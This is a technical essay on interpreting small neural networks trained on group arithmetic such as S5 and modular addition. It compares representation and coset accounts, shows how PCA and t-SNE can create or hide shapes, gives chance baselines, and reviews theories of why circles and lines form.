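Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation of a group assigns each element a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. It is irreducible if it does not split into smaller representations. For modular addition, a rotation by 2πka/p represents the number a, so each circle from the previous sections is an irreducible representation. For S5, the simplest matrices are 5 × 5 matrices of zeros and ones that reorder five coordinates. They all leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and removing that direction leaves the four-dimensional standard representation. The one-dimensional sign representation assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

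In the proposed algorithm, the embeddings supply the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), the hidden layer computes their product ρ(ab), and the output layer scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab.

In the main network of Chughtai and colleagues, the standard representation accounted for 93.0 percent of the variance in the embeddings, and the sign representation for almost all the rest. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions. Traces from the same two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. Deleting the standard representation's product from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. The evidence was weakest for the multiplication itself, because the product accounted for only 11.3 percent of the variance in the neurons tied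 to the standard representation. Most of the variance came from a alone or b alone.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no matrix multiplication except in the one-dimensional sign case. They proposed that neurons compare cosets. For example, a neuron could check whether ab moves the person in chair 5 to chair 1. The permutation b acts first and moves this person to some chair j. The permutation a then moves the person in some chair i to chair 1. So ab moves the person from chair 5 to chair 1 exactly when i = j.

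In an idealised neuron of this kind, a contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for i = 1 to 5, and b contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for j = 1 to 5. The two contributions cancel only when i = j. Each contribution is also constant on a coset. For example, every a that brings the person in chair 3 to chair 1 contributes 0, wherever it moves the other four people.

A ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so a single neuron outputs zero in some cases where i and j differ. A second neuron with opposite signs is positive in those cases, so both output zero only when ab makes the move. When either is positive, the output layer favours permutations that do not make the move. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of starting chair and final chair, are enough to identify any permutation.

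To measure how well a neuron fits this description, Stander and colleagues added up the variance of its values within each coset and divided the sum by the neuron's total variance. A perfect coset neuron scores 0. They tried all 156 subgroups of S5 for each neuron and kept the lowest score. Chance matches from trying so many subgroups cannot explain the results. A neuron with random values would score about 2 on the even permutations and higher on smaller subgroups (the one-element subgroup has to be left out, because every neuron scores 0 on it), while over 99 percent of neurons in 228 networks scored below 1, and most scored below a millionth.

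### Why the evidence fitted both accounts

Comparing logits could not settle the dispute, because a network that counts how many of the 25 chair-to-chair cosets contain both ab and c gives the same scores as one that multiplies matrices and takes a trace. The trace of a permutation's 5 × 5 matrix is the number of people who keep their chairs. For ab followed by the inverse of c, it is the number of people whom ab and c send to the same chair, which is also the number of cosets that contain both. This number is 5 when c = ab and at most 3 otherwise. The standard representation's trace is always 1 less.

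Stander and colleagues also changed the networks directly. Flipping the sign of one input's embeddings cut accuracy to 0, while flipping both left it at 100 percent. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, as the coset account predicts, because a single neuron can then do what otherwise takes a pair. These results are only weak evidence for the account, because Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, ran the same interventions on a network that the account cannot describe and found effects in the same direction.

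Wu and colleagues found that the networks' neurons satisfy both descriptions. Up to scale, the contribution of a permutation g to a neuron has the form

f(g) = aᵀ ρ(g) b

where ρ is one irreducible representation, a is a fixed vector (not the input permutation), and b belongs to a small set of vectors that the group only shuffles among themselves. For the standard representation, this can be a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each chair. The formula is linear in the entries of ρ(g), as Chughtai and colleagues observed. And since ρ(g)b depends only on where g sends one chair, f is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set.

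This also solved the puzzle of why networks learned the standard four-dimensional representation of S5 more often than the other four-dimensional one, which is the standard representation multiplied by the sign. The latter's smallest set has ten vectors, so a full circuit needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard representation.

To test their account, Wu and colleagues turned it into proofs of accuracy for 100 networks trained on S5. The proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time a full check takes. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, and inspection showed that many of these lacked some of the required neurons or used more than one vector a where the formula needs a single one. Proofs based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network, but this does not refute the coset account, because a proof can fail when its bound is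 too loose. The reconciliation is well supported for about half the networks and incomplete for the rest.

Theory now supports part of it. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that when a two-layer network is trained on the whole operation table of any finite group, each neuron almost surely settles on one irreducible representation and takes the form aᵀρ(g)b. Their network squares its inputs, whereas the others use ReLU. The theorem also does not establish that b belongs to a small shuffled set, so it leaves the coset pattern unexplained.

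In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) restricted the embeddings and output weights to chosen subspaces throughout training to find which patterns across the 120 tokens the weights must contain. Unrestricted networks took a median of 64,050 steps to generalise.

| Subspace | Dimensions | Best test accuracy | Median steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full space | 120 | 100% | 64,050 |
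| One four-dimensional irreducible representation | 16 | 100% | 150 |
| Coset basis | 5 | 1.7% | Never |
| Completed coset basis | 17 | 100% | 150 |
| Top principal directions of a trained network | 16 | 96.9% | Not counted |

The failure of the five-dimensional coset basis is not evidence against the coset account as a whole, because the 25 chair-to-chair tests together span 17 dimensions and the completed 17-dimensional basis worked. The results for the principal directions show that PCA can miss part of an embedding's representation, because it selects the directions with the most variance. These directions came from a network that had solved the task, but networks confined to them stalled below full accuracy.

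Unrestricted networks also moved towards the same 16-dimensional subspace. After training, a median of 90.5 percent of the squared size of their embeddings lay in it, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. But eight of the twenty networks ended with only 33 to 57 percent there and still generalised fully, so a network can solve the task without concentrating its embeddings in this subspace.

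### Ten colourings of one plot

For S5 and the random-number generators, the structure of the task suggested what to look for. This is less clear for modular exponentiation, the task of finding the remainder when a^b is divided by c. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, trained a transformer on this task with c up to 100. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750, its accuracy rose from about 20 percent to 100 percent for c = 23, 46, 69 and 92, which are all the multiples of 23 up to 100. This suggested that the embeddings might encode relations between integers.

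They plotted the tokens 1 to 100 on the leading principal components before and after the jump, and coloured the points in ten ways:

- by the number itself, by parity, by lowest prime factor, by whether the number is prime, and by how many divisors it has;
- by Euler's totient, which counts the smaller numbers that share no factor with it;
- by multiplicative order modulo 7, which is the smallest power of the number that leaves remainder 1;
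- by whether the number is a primitive root modulo 11, meaning that its powers produce every non-zero remainder;
- by remainder modulo 5, and by whether the number is a multiple of 23, 31 or 39.

Before the jump in accuracy, the points formed six groups with no clear relation to the numbers' values, and tokens with small prime factors clustered slightly. Afterwards, Africa and colleagues described the points as more centralised under nearly every colouring. This is a single observation, because every colouring shows the same points in the same positions. They note that it may reflect meaningful organisation or only compression. The jump had suggested colouring the multiples of 23, but these showed no clear structure afterwards. The network could still encode these properties in directions outside the plot.

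If one of the ten colourings had produced neat groups, the match could have been a coincidence rather than a sign that the network encodes that property. If an irrelevant property has a 5 percent chance of looking like a match, the chance of at least one false match among ten independent properties is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The real properties also overlap. Parity and lowest prime factor both put the same fifty even numbers in one group, so a single accidental grouping could seem to confirm two hypotheses. Several colourings also involve an arbitrary choice. Remainders modulo 3 or primitive roots modulo 13 would have been just as reasonable, so the pool of possible colourings is much larger than ten.

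An exact match can be strong evidence even when many possible matches were available. Power and colleagues could have compared their clusters with the cosets of any of the 156 subgroups of S5, which have fewer than 19,000 cosets between them. But there are over 100 trillion ways to choose ten permutations out of 120, so a cluster that contains exactly the ten members of a coset is very unlikely to be an accident. Many arrangements of points would fit the description "more centralised", so it is weaker evidence.

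When the match is looser, a researcher can shuffle the properties among the tokens, repeat the whole search over colourings, and record the best match each time. The real match should be closer than nearly all of these. A researcher who chose a property after looking at one network's plot also needs to test that same property on networks trained from other random starting points.

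## Shapes that the projection creates or hides

Most of the plots so far show two principal components out of a hundred or more. Such a plot can miss several clean circles in the network, and it can show an arch, a loop or a polygon that has nothing to do with arithmetic.

### Four circles and no visible ring

If the embeddings contain K circles in K separate planes, all with the same variance, each circle supplies two principal components. The 2K components have equal variance, so any two of them hold 2/(2K) = 1/K of the total. A plot of the first two components therefore shows all of the variance if there is one circle, but only a quarter of it if there are four.

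575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public pair of training runs, illustrates this. The larger run follows the set-up of Nanda and colleagues for addition modulo 113. The network had memorised its training pairs by epoch 136, passed 90 percent accuracy on unseen pairs at epoch 10,017, and ended at 100 percent. Four frequencies account for 92 percent of the variance in its embeddings. The eight largest singular values are 6.19, 6.00, 5.63, 5.43, 5.18, 4.85, 4.73 and 4.63. Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, so the first two components hold 32 percent of the variance in these eight and 30 percent of the total.

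The PCA plot of the finished network is a shapeless cloud. 575-lab found it visually indistinguishable from the plots made at the start of training and during memorisation. But when they projected the embeddings onto the plane of each of the four frequencies, they saw a clean circle. The points' distances from the centre varied by only 5 to 8 percent.

The smaller run, modulo 53, imitates the setting in which Liu and colleagues saw a circle appear in the first two components. It also ended with four frequencies, 29 percent of the variance in the top plane and no visible circle. The findings are compatible because networks differ in how many frequencies they learn and how evenly the variance is spread across them. The effective dimension D, which Liu and colleagues tracked, would have revealed the structure whether or not a circle was visible, since four equal circles give D = 8 and random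 embeddings of this size give a D in the dozens.

575-lab saved the larger network every 100 epochs, so we can tell when each circle formed. They measured in-plane purity, the share of the variation inside a frequency's plane that follows that frequency.

| Frequency | Share of variance at epoch 1,000 | Share at the jump in accuracy | Final share | Epoch at which purity passed 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
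| 34 | 4.7% | 14.4% | 20.2% | 4,100 |
| 21 | 2.8% | 16.8% | 27.2% | 8,400 |
| 44 | 2.2% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 9,600 |
| 26 | 2.4% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 10,300 |

One circle was clean almost 6,000 epochs before the network generalised, and the last formed just after it generalised. This supports the suggestion that periodic order forms early and becomes prominent later. Someone relying on PCA plots would have concluded that no circle formed.

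Some frequencies grew and then disappeared. Frequency 25 accounted for 7 percent of the variance at epoch 12,000 before it faded, and frequency 6 rose to 2.8 percent and fell back to 0.1 percent. In an earlier run with the same settings, random seed and data, frequency 6 survived, and the network ended with five frequencies and 99.84 percent accuracy. 575-lab attributes the divergence to tiny rounding differences on the GPU, which grew over 40,000 steps. The set of circles in one network therefore depends partly on chance.

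### Components from different circles

PCA orders components by variance alone and has no information about which two belong to the same circle. Take one circle of frequency 3 and another of frequency 17, neither perfectly round. The first has variance 1.05 along its cosine and 0.95 along its sine, and the second has 1.02 and 0.98. In order of variance, the components are the cosine of frequency 3, the cosine of frequency 17, the sine of frequency 17 and the sine of frequency 3. The usual plot of the first two then has these coordinates for token a:

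(cos(2π·3a/p), cos(2π·17a/p))

The points lie on a Lissajous curve because the two coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. To see a circle, one would have to plot the second component against the third, or the first against the fourth.

If the variances are even closer, PCA may return mixtures of the two frequencies instead of pure waves, because a mixture then explains about as much variance as either wave alone. In a trained network, small irregularities determine which mixture PCA returns.

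Zhong and colleagues came across many embeddings that did not look like circles in their networks for addition modulo 59. In one network, the first principal component formed a rough line when they plotted it against the tokens in a suitable order. In another, the first three components traced a curve in three dimensions that resembled a Lissajous curve. Such cases were more common in deeper networks, and in a simple network that concatenated the two embeddings rather than adding them. Zhong and colleagues left them for future study, and filtered them out with a measure called circularity. If v_(l,j) is the coordinate of token j on component l, the circularity is

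c = (1/4) Σ_l max_k [ 2 / (p Σ_j v_(l,j)²) · |Σ_j v_(l,j) e^(2πijk/p)|² ]

where l runs from 1 to 4 and i is the imaginary unit. The expression in brackets is the share of component l's variance that has frequency k. The formula takes the strongest frequency for each of the first four components and averages the four shares. Pure waves give c = 1. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular if c was at least 0.995, and their two main networks scored about 0.998.

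The formula treats each component separately, so it doesn't test whether two of them share a frequency. In the example above, all four components are pure waves, so c = 1, even though plotting the first two against each other gives a Lissajous curve. If PCA mixed the two circles equally, each component would be half frequency 3 and half frequency 17, and c would fall to 0.5 even though both circles were intact. Zhong and colleagues describe non-circular embeddings as ones that form no circle in any plane, but a low score doesn't show that no such circle exists.

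*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* offers an explanation for these embeddings. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the PCA plots with the Fourier transform of each principal component. In a network that adds modulo 91, the first two components both had frequency 35 and together formed a ring of 13 clusters, each containing seven tokens. The tokens clustered because 35 and 91 share the factor 7, which puts tokens that differ by 13 at the same angle. The third and fourth components both had frequency 8 and formed a second ring. Plotting the first component against the third combined the two frequencies and gave a Lissajous curve instead of a ring.

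McCracken and colleagues conclude that this explanation answers every question Zhong and colleagues left open about non-circular embeddings. It is convincing for the Lissajous-like curves, even though the published plots use a different modulus. But it doesn't account for the low circularity scores, because a network whose components are all pure waves would have passed the filter. Mixing within components is a more likely cause of those scores.

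It also leaves the line unexplained, because the line is a pattern in one component, not a pair. A straight ramp across the tokens is far from a pure wave, since its strongest frequency accounts for only about 61 percent of its variance and multiples of that frequency account for the rest. In about a quarter of their training runs, McCracken and colleagues found neurons that combine several multiples of one frequency. Those neurons might be related to the line-like components, but they did not test this.

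### Arches from a smooth order

PCA can also turn data with no interesting shape into a neat curve. A random walk is the standard example. It starts at the origin and adds an independent random step each time, so in a high-dimensional space it heads nowhere in particular. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA makes of its positions. For a long walk of n steps in a space with many more than n dimensions, the coordinate on component k at time t is proportional to

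cos(πkt/n)

and the component explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first therefore holds 61 percent and the second 15 percent. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

The circulant argument from the first section explains this. Two positions on the walk share every step up to the earlier one, so nearby positions are similar and the similarity declines gradually with separation. For a long walk, the similarity matrix has nearly the same eigenvectors as a circulant matrix, and those eigenvectors are waves. With θ = πt/n, the first two coordinates are proportional to cos θ and cos 2θ. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the plot is a parabola. The first and third components give an S-shaped cubic. A random walk that returns to its starting point has an exactly circulant structure, and its first two components form a complete circle.

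These curves have misled people who study neural networks. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, by hardmath123, describes a 2016 paper that applied PCA to a network's weights over the course of training and found oscillations that its author could not easily explain. *The purposeful drunkard*, a LessWrong post, reports the same effect in follow-up work on modular addition, where a PCA plot of a random sampler's path through a network's weights suggested a hidden drift that no other measurement confirmed. The post also describes plots of activations from successive layers in which people saw one behaviour that grows with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers, the same shapes as the first two principal components of a random walk.

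Smoothness has this effect in other kinds of data too. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's work on brain recordings, where signals that vary smoothly in time or space produce oscillating components even if nothing in the brain oscillates. They also draw three data sets with identical principal components: a single cloud, a group of clusters and the outline of a dinosaur.

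Statisticians have long known a version of this artefact as the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They measured how often each pair of members disagreed, then compressed the larger values because small differences are more reliable. They then used multidimensional scaling, a method related to PCA that places points so that their distances match a given table as closely as possible. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

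To explain this, Diaconis and colleagues considered points spaced evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with the dissimilarity between x and y set to 1 − e^(−|x − y|). The two ends are 1 apart, and each is 0.5 from the middle. After compression, these distances become 0.63 and 0.39. The ends are now less than twice as far from each other as from the middle, so the three points no longer fit on a straight line, and the line has to bend. Diaconis and colleagues proved that the first two coordinates of a point x are approximately proportional to

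sin(3.67(x − 1/2)) and cos(6.39(x − 1/2))

This curve is a horseshoe whose tips turn slightly inwards. The points differ only in their position on the line, but the plot needs two axes to show it.

Unlike successive positions on a random walk, which are similar by construction, the embeddings of different tokens start out independent, so PCA initially has no smooth order to bend. If the numbers 0 to 99 lie in order along an arch after training, then training has made neighbouring numbers similar, which is a real finding. The second axis needs no meaning of its own, because an order along a line would produce the same arch. Finding 0 and 99 at one end of that axis and 50 at the other therefore does not show that the network encodes how far a number is from the middle.

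### Clumps and gaps in t-SNE plots

Some early plots of these networks used t-SNE, which has different weaknesses. It converts the distances between points into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then arranges the points on a plane so that their neighbour probabilities there roughly match. A setting called perplexity sets roughly how many neighbours count for each point. Distant points have little influence, so the size of a group in the plot and the gap between two groups are poor guides to the original distances. At a low perplexity, t-SNE can break a featureless cloud into clumps. It can also cut a ring open, and different random starts can give different layouts.

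t-SNE never receives the token labels, so it could produce agreement with arithmetic only by luck. In the plots of Power and colleagues, the order of the numbers around the ring and the match between clusters and cosets are therefore good evidence of structure in the embeddings. The roundness of the ring and the spacing of the clusters are much weaker evidence.

### Polygons from crowding

Regular polygons can form because a network has too few dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network to compress a list of unrelated features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it:

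x′ = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

Each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one feature. With five features and two dimensions, the arrangement of these directions depended on how often the features were active. When all five were always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was zero 90 percent of the time, the network kept all five, and their directions formed a regular pentagon.

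The pentagon reduces interference. If only feature i is active, the output for feature j also receives a false signal equal to the dot product of the two features' directions. The ReLU turns negative signals into zero, and a negative bias b can cancel small positive ones. The five directions therefore spread out as far as they can. Neighbours in a pentagon of unit vectors have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.31, and the other pairs have cos 144° = −0.81.

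These are the same numbers as in the worked example of five tokens on a circle of frequency 2, so the similarity table for five unrelated features is identical, apart from the order of its rows, to the one for addition modulo 5. The two cases differ only in the order of the tokens around the polygon, and with five tokens the order is weak evidence. There are 12 ways to arrange five labelled points around a circle, not counting rotations and reflections, and two of them fit modular addition (frequencies 1 and 2), so a randomly ordered pentagon would match one time in six. For seven tokens, such as the days of the week, the chance falls to 3 in 360, and for 113 tokens it is practically zero.

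Crowding is also unlikely to cause the circles in most networks for modular addition, because 113 tokens can all be at right angles to each other in 128 dimensions. It is a more plausible cause in experiments that restrict the embeddings to two dimensions, where even a network that only had to distinguish its tokens might space them around a circle.

### Tests against chance

A researcher can test a periodic pattern by shuffling the token labels and recomputing the Fourier spectrum. For p = 113, each of the 56 frequencies then holds 1.8 percent of the variance on average. The strongest will hold more, but for embeddings with about eight main dimensions, like those of 575-lab's network, a rough calculation suggests that it exceeds 5 percent in only about one shuffle in a hundred. The four frequencies the network learned each held between 17 and 27 percent.

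Random matrices provide a baseline for judging how much variance the top components hold. Because PCA sorts its components by variance, the first few look important even in pure noise, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein point out. If 113 random embeddings in 128 dimensions divided their variance equally, each component would hold 0.9 percent, but according to random-matrix theory the first two hold about 3 percent each. The first two components of 575-lab's network together held 30 percent, so its shapeless cloud was far from random. The singular values were more informative than the plot. Eight components of similar size held about 92 percent of the variance, which is what four circles would produce.

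A reader's comment on *the purposeful drunkard* proposes a permutation test that resamples the data to break its correlations, repeats the PCA many times, and compares the eigenvalues. For embeddings, this means shuffling the entries of each dimension separately, since moving whole vectors from token to token leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. The test can reject independent noise, but a random walk would also pass it, because the walk's first component holds 61 percent of the variance, far more than in the shuffled copies. For checkpoints or layers, which come in a fixed sequence, simulated random walks of the same length are a better baseline.

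Projecting the embeddings onto the plane that the Fourier transform gives for a single frequency separates circles that PCA mixes. But this projection has its own bias. It selects the plane in which the chosen frequency is strongest, so even random embeddings will look a little like a ring.

In-plane purity makes it possible to correct for this bias. For random embeddings with d dimensions, the part of the projection that follows frequency k has variance proportional to d. The p − 3 other independent patterns across the tokens (leaving out the constant one and the two waves of frequency k) each contribute one unit. The expected purity is therefore about

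d / (d + p − 3)

which is 54 percent for d = 128 and p = 113. This agrees with the baseline of about 50 percent that 575-lab give. The four circles in their larger network reached 97.6 to 99.6 percent.

The baseline falls if the embeddings vary mainly in a few directions, because the effective number of dimensions then takes the place of d. This may explain why purity initially dropped below 50 percent for all four frequencies, to as low as 35.9 percent for frequency 44. Random embeddings concentrated in about 60 dimensions would have the same purity, so the drop is not necessarily a sign that early training disorders the planes, which is how 575-lab interpreted it. The baseline also depends on the number of tokens. For the network that adds modulo 53, the formula gives 72 percent rather than 50, but the network's circles have purities of 98.7 to 99.3 percent, well above either figure.

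## Why training produces lines and circles

Tests against chance can show that a circle is really in the embeddings, but not why it formed. In some theories, the cause is the task, and circles form because ordered embeddings make it easier for the later layers to give the right answers. In another, the cause is the data, and tokens that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings regardless of how the model uses them.

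### The parallelogram condition

Liu and colleagues built their theory on a very simple network. It adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to a feedforward network, called the decoder:

(a, b) → Dec(E_a + E_b)

Training adjusts both the embeddings and the decoder. The task is ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to p − 1, without wrapping round.

The embeddings of four numbers i, j, m and n form a parallelogram if E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n. In practice, the two sums only need to match within a small tolerance. The midpoint of E_i and E_j is then the same as the midpoint of E_m and E_n, just as the two diagonals of a parallelogram share a midpoint. Two propositions connect this condition to arithmetic.

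Proposition 1: if the training loss is zero, every parallelogram satisfies i + j = m + n. Suppose E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n. The decoder receives the same vector for both pairs, so it gives the same output. Zero loss makes that output correct for both, and different sums have different correct outputs, so the sums must be equal. (The proof needs both pairs to be in the training set, because zero training loss guarantees nothing about other pairs.)

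Proposition 2 adds the assumption that the decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs. Any two training pairs with the same sum then form a parallelogram. If the pairs are (i, j) and (m, n), zero loss means that Dec(E_i + E_j) = Dec(E_m + E_n). By the added assumption, E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n.

Parallelograms let the network generalize to pairs it wasn't trained on. Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training set, 5 + 9 is not, and the four embeddings form a parallelogram. The decoder has learned to output 14 for E_6 + E_8. At test time it receives E_5 + E_9, which is the same vector, so it outputs 14.

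The assumption in Proposition 2 is strong. A classifier only has to give the right answer the highest logit, and a ReLU layer sends many different inputs to the same output. A flexible decoder can therefore learn the training pairs without forcing the embeddings into parallelograms. Liu and colleagues found that real networks usually form fewer parallelograms than the theory allows. In a test with only four numbers, the networks formed more when the embeddings learned faster than the decoder.

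### From parallelograms to a line

For ordinary addition, k + (k + 2) equals (k + 1) + (k + 1). If both pairs are in the training set, Proposition 2 gives

E_(k+2) − E_(k+1) = E_(k+1) − E_k

so the step from one number to the next stays the same. When this holds for every k, the embeddings are E_k = s + k·t, where s is a starting point and t is a fixed step. This is a straight line with evenly spaced numbers.

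A training set with gaps can force the same line indirectly. Liu and colleagues give an example with the numbers 0 to 5:

| Training pairs with equal sums | Equation |
|---|---|
| 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 | E_0 + E_4 = E_1 + E_3 |
| 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 | E_1 + E_5 = E_2 + E_4 |
| 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 | E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1 |
| 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 | E_2 + E_4 = 2E_3 |

Take one embedding dimension and put 0 at position 0 and 1 at position 1. The equation from 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 puts 2 at position 2. The equation from 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 puts 4 one place beyond 3, and combining this with the last row puts 3 at position 3 and 4 at position 4. The remaining equation puts 5 at position 5. Seven of the 21 possible pairs are enough to fix the line. (Liu and colleagues count eight because 2 + 4 appears twice in their list.)

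The same calculation applies in every embedding dimension. The starting point and the step are always free, so the equations leave at least two degrees of freedom per dimension. The equations force the embeddings onto a line exactly when these two are the only degrees of freedom in each dimension.

### The representation quality index and the data threshold

Liu and colleagues measure how close trained embeddings come to this ideal with the representation quality index:

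RQI = (parallelograms present in the embeddings) / (parallelograms possible for these numbers)

The index is 1 for an evenly spaced line and almost certainly 0 for random embeddings. The numbers 0 to 3 give three possible parallelograms, from 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. Any two of them imply the third, so if equality must be exact, the index can only be 0, 1/3 or 1.

For p = 10 there are 55 possible pairs, counting a + b and b + a as one. Liu and colleagues drew random training sets of different sizes and calculated how often the equations allow only a line. The probability rose sharply at around 40 percent of the data, or 22 pairs. They then trained networks and counted the steps until the index passed 0.95. This number also changed sharply at around 40 percent. The theory predicts that more data makes the line form faster above the threshold. The networks followed that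 trend, but their times differed from the predicted ones.

The threshold of 40 percent is specific to this small problem. Liu and colleagues found a threshold of about 50 percent for permutations of three objects, while Tang and colleagues' transformers generalised from 20 percent of the pairs modulo 197. For ordinary addition, the number of positions to determine grows with p and the number of pairs with p², so the share of pairs needed to generalise should fall as p increases.

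The best evidence for the theory comes from predicting accuracy. Liu and colleagues counted an unseen pair as solvable if it formed a parallelogram with a training pair. For p = 10 and one-dimensional embeddings, the predicted accuracy closely matched the measured accuracy. They don't expect such agreement in higher dimensions, where the index is too strict. If embeddings formed a perfect line in one dimension and were random in the others, the index would be close to 0, but a decoder that ignored the random dimensions could still answer every question correctly.

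### Why parallelograms cannot explain a circle

This argument fails for modular addition. If all pairs whose sums have the same remainder mod p formed parallelograms, the embeddings would again have to be E_k = s + k·t. But 1 + (p − 1) and 0 + 0 also have the same remainder, so E_1 + E_(p−1) = 2E_0. Substituting the formula gives p·t = 0, so the step t is zero and all the tokens have the same embedding.

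On a circle of radius 1 and frequency k, the sum of two embeddings is

E_a + E_b = 2 cos(πk(a − b)/p) · (cos(πk(a + b)/p), sin(πk(a + b)/p))

Adding p to a + b either leaves the direction of the vector on the right unchanged or reverses it. Pairs with the same answer therefore have sums on the same line through the centre, but at different distances from the centre. In the example of five tokens at frequency 2, the pairs 0 + 0, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 all have the answer 0, and their sums lie on the horizontal axis at 2, −1.62 and 0.62. For an odd prime p, no two different pairs with the same answer have the same sum, so a perfect circle contains no parallelograms. If we extended the representation quality index to modular addition, a perfect circle would score 0.

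Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their own network for modular addition, the decoder divides the plane into regions like slices of pizza. Two vectors in the same slice produce the same answer, so they are effectively close together even when the Euclidean distance between them is large. Liu and colleagues suggest defining parallelograms with a distance taken from the decoder. But the slices are known only after training, so such a theory would no longer predict the shape from the training set alone. Their theory explains the lines in ordinary addition, but for modular addition they rely mainly on PCA plots of a transformer.

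### Clustering and alignment forces

In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat trained the two-dimensional network described in the first section to add modulo 17, using 80 percent of the 153 distinct pairs. The embeddings formed circles or grids, though many of the grids were imperfect.

In a grid, a step in a given direction always adds the same number. For example, if a step right adds 1 and a step up adds 4, the token at x steps right and y steps up from 0 is x + 4y modulo 17. Adding two embeddings adds their steps, so each possible sum vector corresponds to only one answer. The same answer can have several separate positions, so the tokens do not have to collapse to a point.

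Muşat explains both shapes by forces between pair sums, the vectors E_a + E_b that the later layers receive. Let x and y be two pair sums from the training set. The clustering force on x is

- g_r (x − y) / |x − y|² if the answers differ, which pushes x away from y
- −g_a (x − y) / |x − y| if the answers are the same, which pulls x towards y

The constants g_r and g_a set the strength of the repulsion and the attraction. The repulsion grows as the sums get closer because the classifier needs a steeper boundary to separate them.

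The alignment force acts only when x and y point to the same side of the origin (x · y > 0). It is f_a · y/|y| if their answers are the same and −f_a · y/|y| if they differ. Muşat attributes the force to weight decay, which shrinks the hidden layer's biases even more than its weights. Each hidden unit's boundary then passes close to the origin, and only its direction can vary. A unit that points towards y raises the logit of y's answer for every sum on that side of the origin, and most for those furthest out. Moving in y's direction therefore reduces the loss for sums with the same answer as y, while moving the opposite way reduces it for other sums. This favours placing the sums for each answer on a line through the origin, which is the arrangement a circle produces.

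Weight decay affected the shapes. Without it, none of 100 networks formed a circle, and their average accuracy on unseen pairs was 18 percent. With the strongest weight decay, 18 of 100 formed a circle. Those 18 averaged 60 percent accuracy on unseen pairs, compared with 47 percent for the other 82.

To test the explanation, Muşat replaced the network with 17 particles that moved only under these forces. The particles started at random positions and formed circles, grids and imperfect grids. The number of circles in 100 runs was 0 when f_a was 0.5, 17 when it was 1 and 56 when it was 2.

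The simulation shows that these forces are enough to produce the shapes, but not that training exerts them. Muşat chose the constants by hand and describes his argument for the forces as qualitative. His test for a circle is also loose, since it requires only that the furthest embedding be less than 1.2 times as far from the origin as the nearest. It ignores the order of the tokens, so a ring caused by crowding would also pass.

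### The largest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked which network training should favour in the end, rather than how it gets there. Their network receives one-hot inputs and has one hidden layer, which squares its inputs and has no biases. Each hidden neuron has three lists of p weights, u, v and w. The logit for answer c is a sum over neurons:

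logit(c) = Σ (u_a + v_b)² w_c

The values of u_a across all neurons act as the embedding of token a when it comes first, and the values of v_b act as the embedding of token b when it comes second.

The margin is the smallest lead that the correct answer has over its closest rival, across all p² questions. Doubling every weight multiplies the margin by eight, so a fair comparison needs a fixed total size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues measure it with the L2,3 norm: cube the length of each neuron's weight vector, add the cubes and take the cube root. For a network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, they proved that every neuron in a network with the largest possible margin either is zero or has the form

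u_a = λ cos(2πka/p + θ_u), v_b = λ cos(2πkb/p + θ_v), w_c = λ cos(2πkc/p + θ_w)

with θ_u + θ_v = θ_w. Each neuron has a single frequency k, and the network as a whole uses every frequency.

To see why one frequency per neuron is best, expand the square into u_a² + 2u_a v_b + v_b². Only the middle term depends on both inputs. The other two give the correct answer no average advantage, because for any fixed a or b every answer is equally common. When the phases match, the neuron's average lead is proportional to

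Σ_k U_k V_k W_k

where U_k, V_k and W_k are the strengths of frequency k in the three lists. The norm limits the sum of the squares of these strengths. Dividing a neuron equally between two frequencies multiplies each strength by 1/√2, or 0.71, and each product by 0.35. The two products together give only 0.71 of the lead that a single frequency gives.

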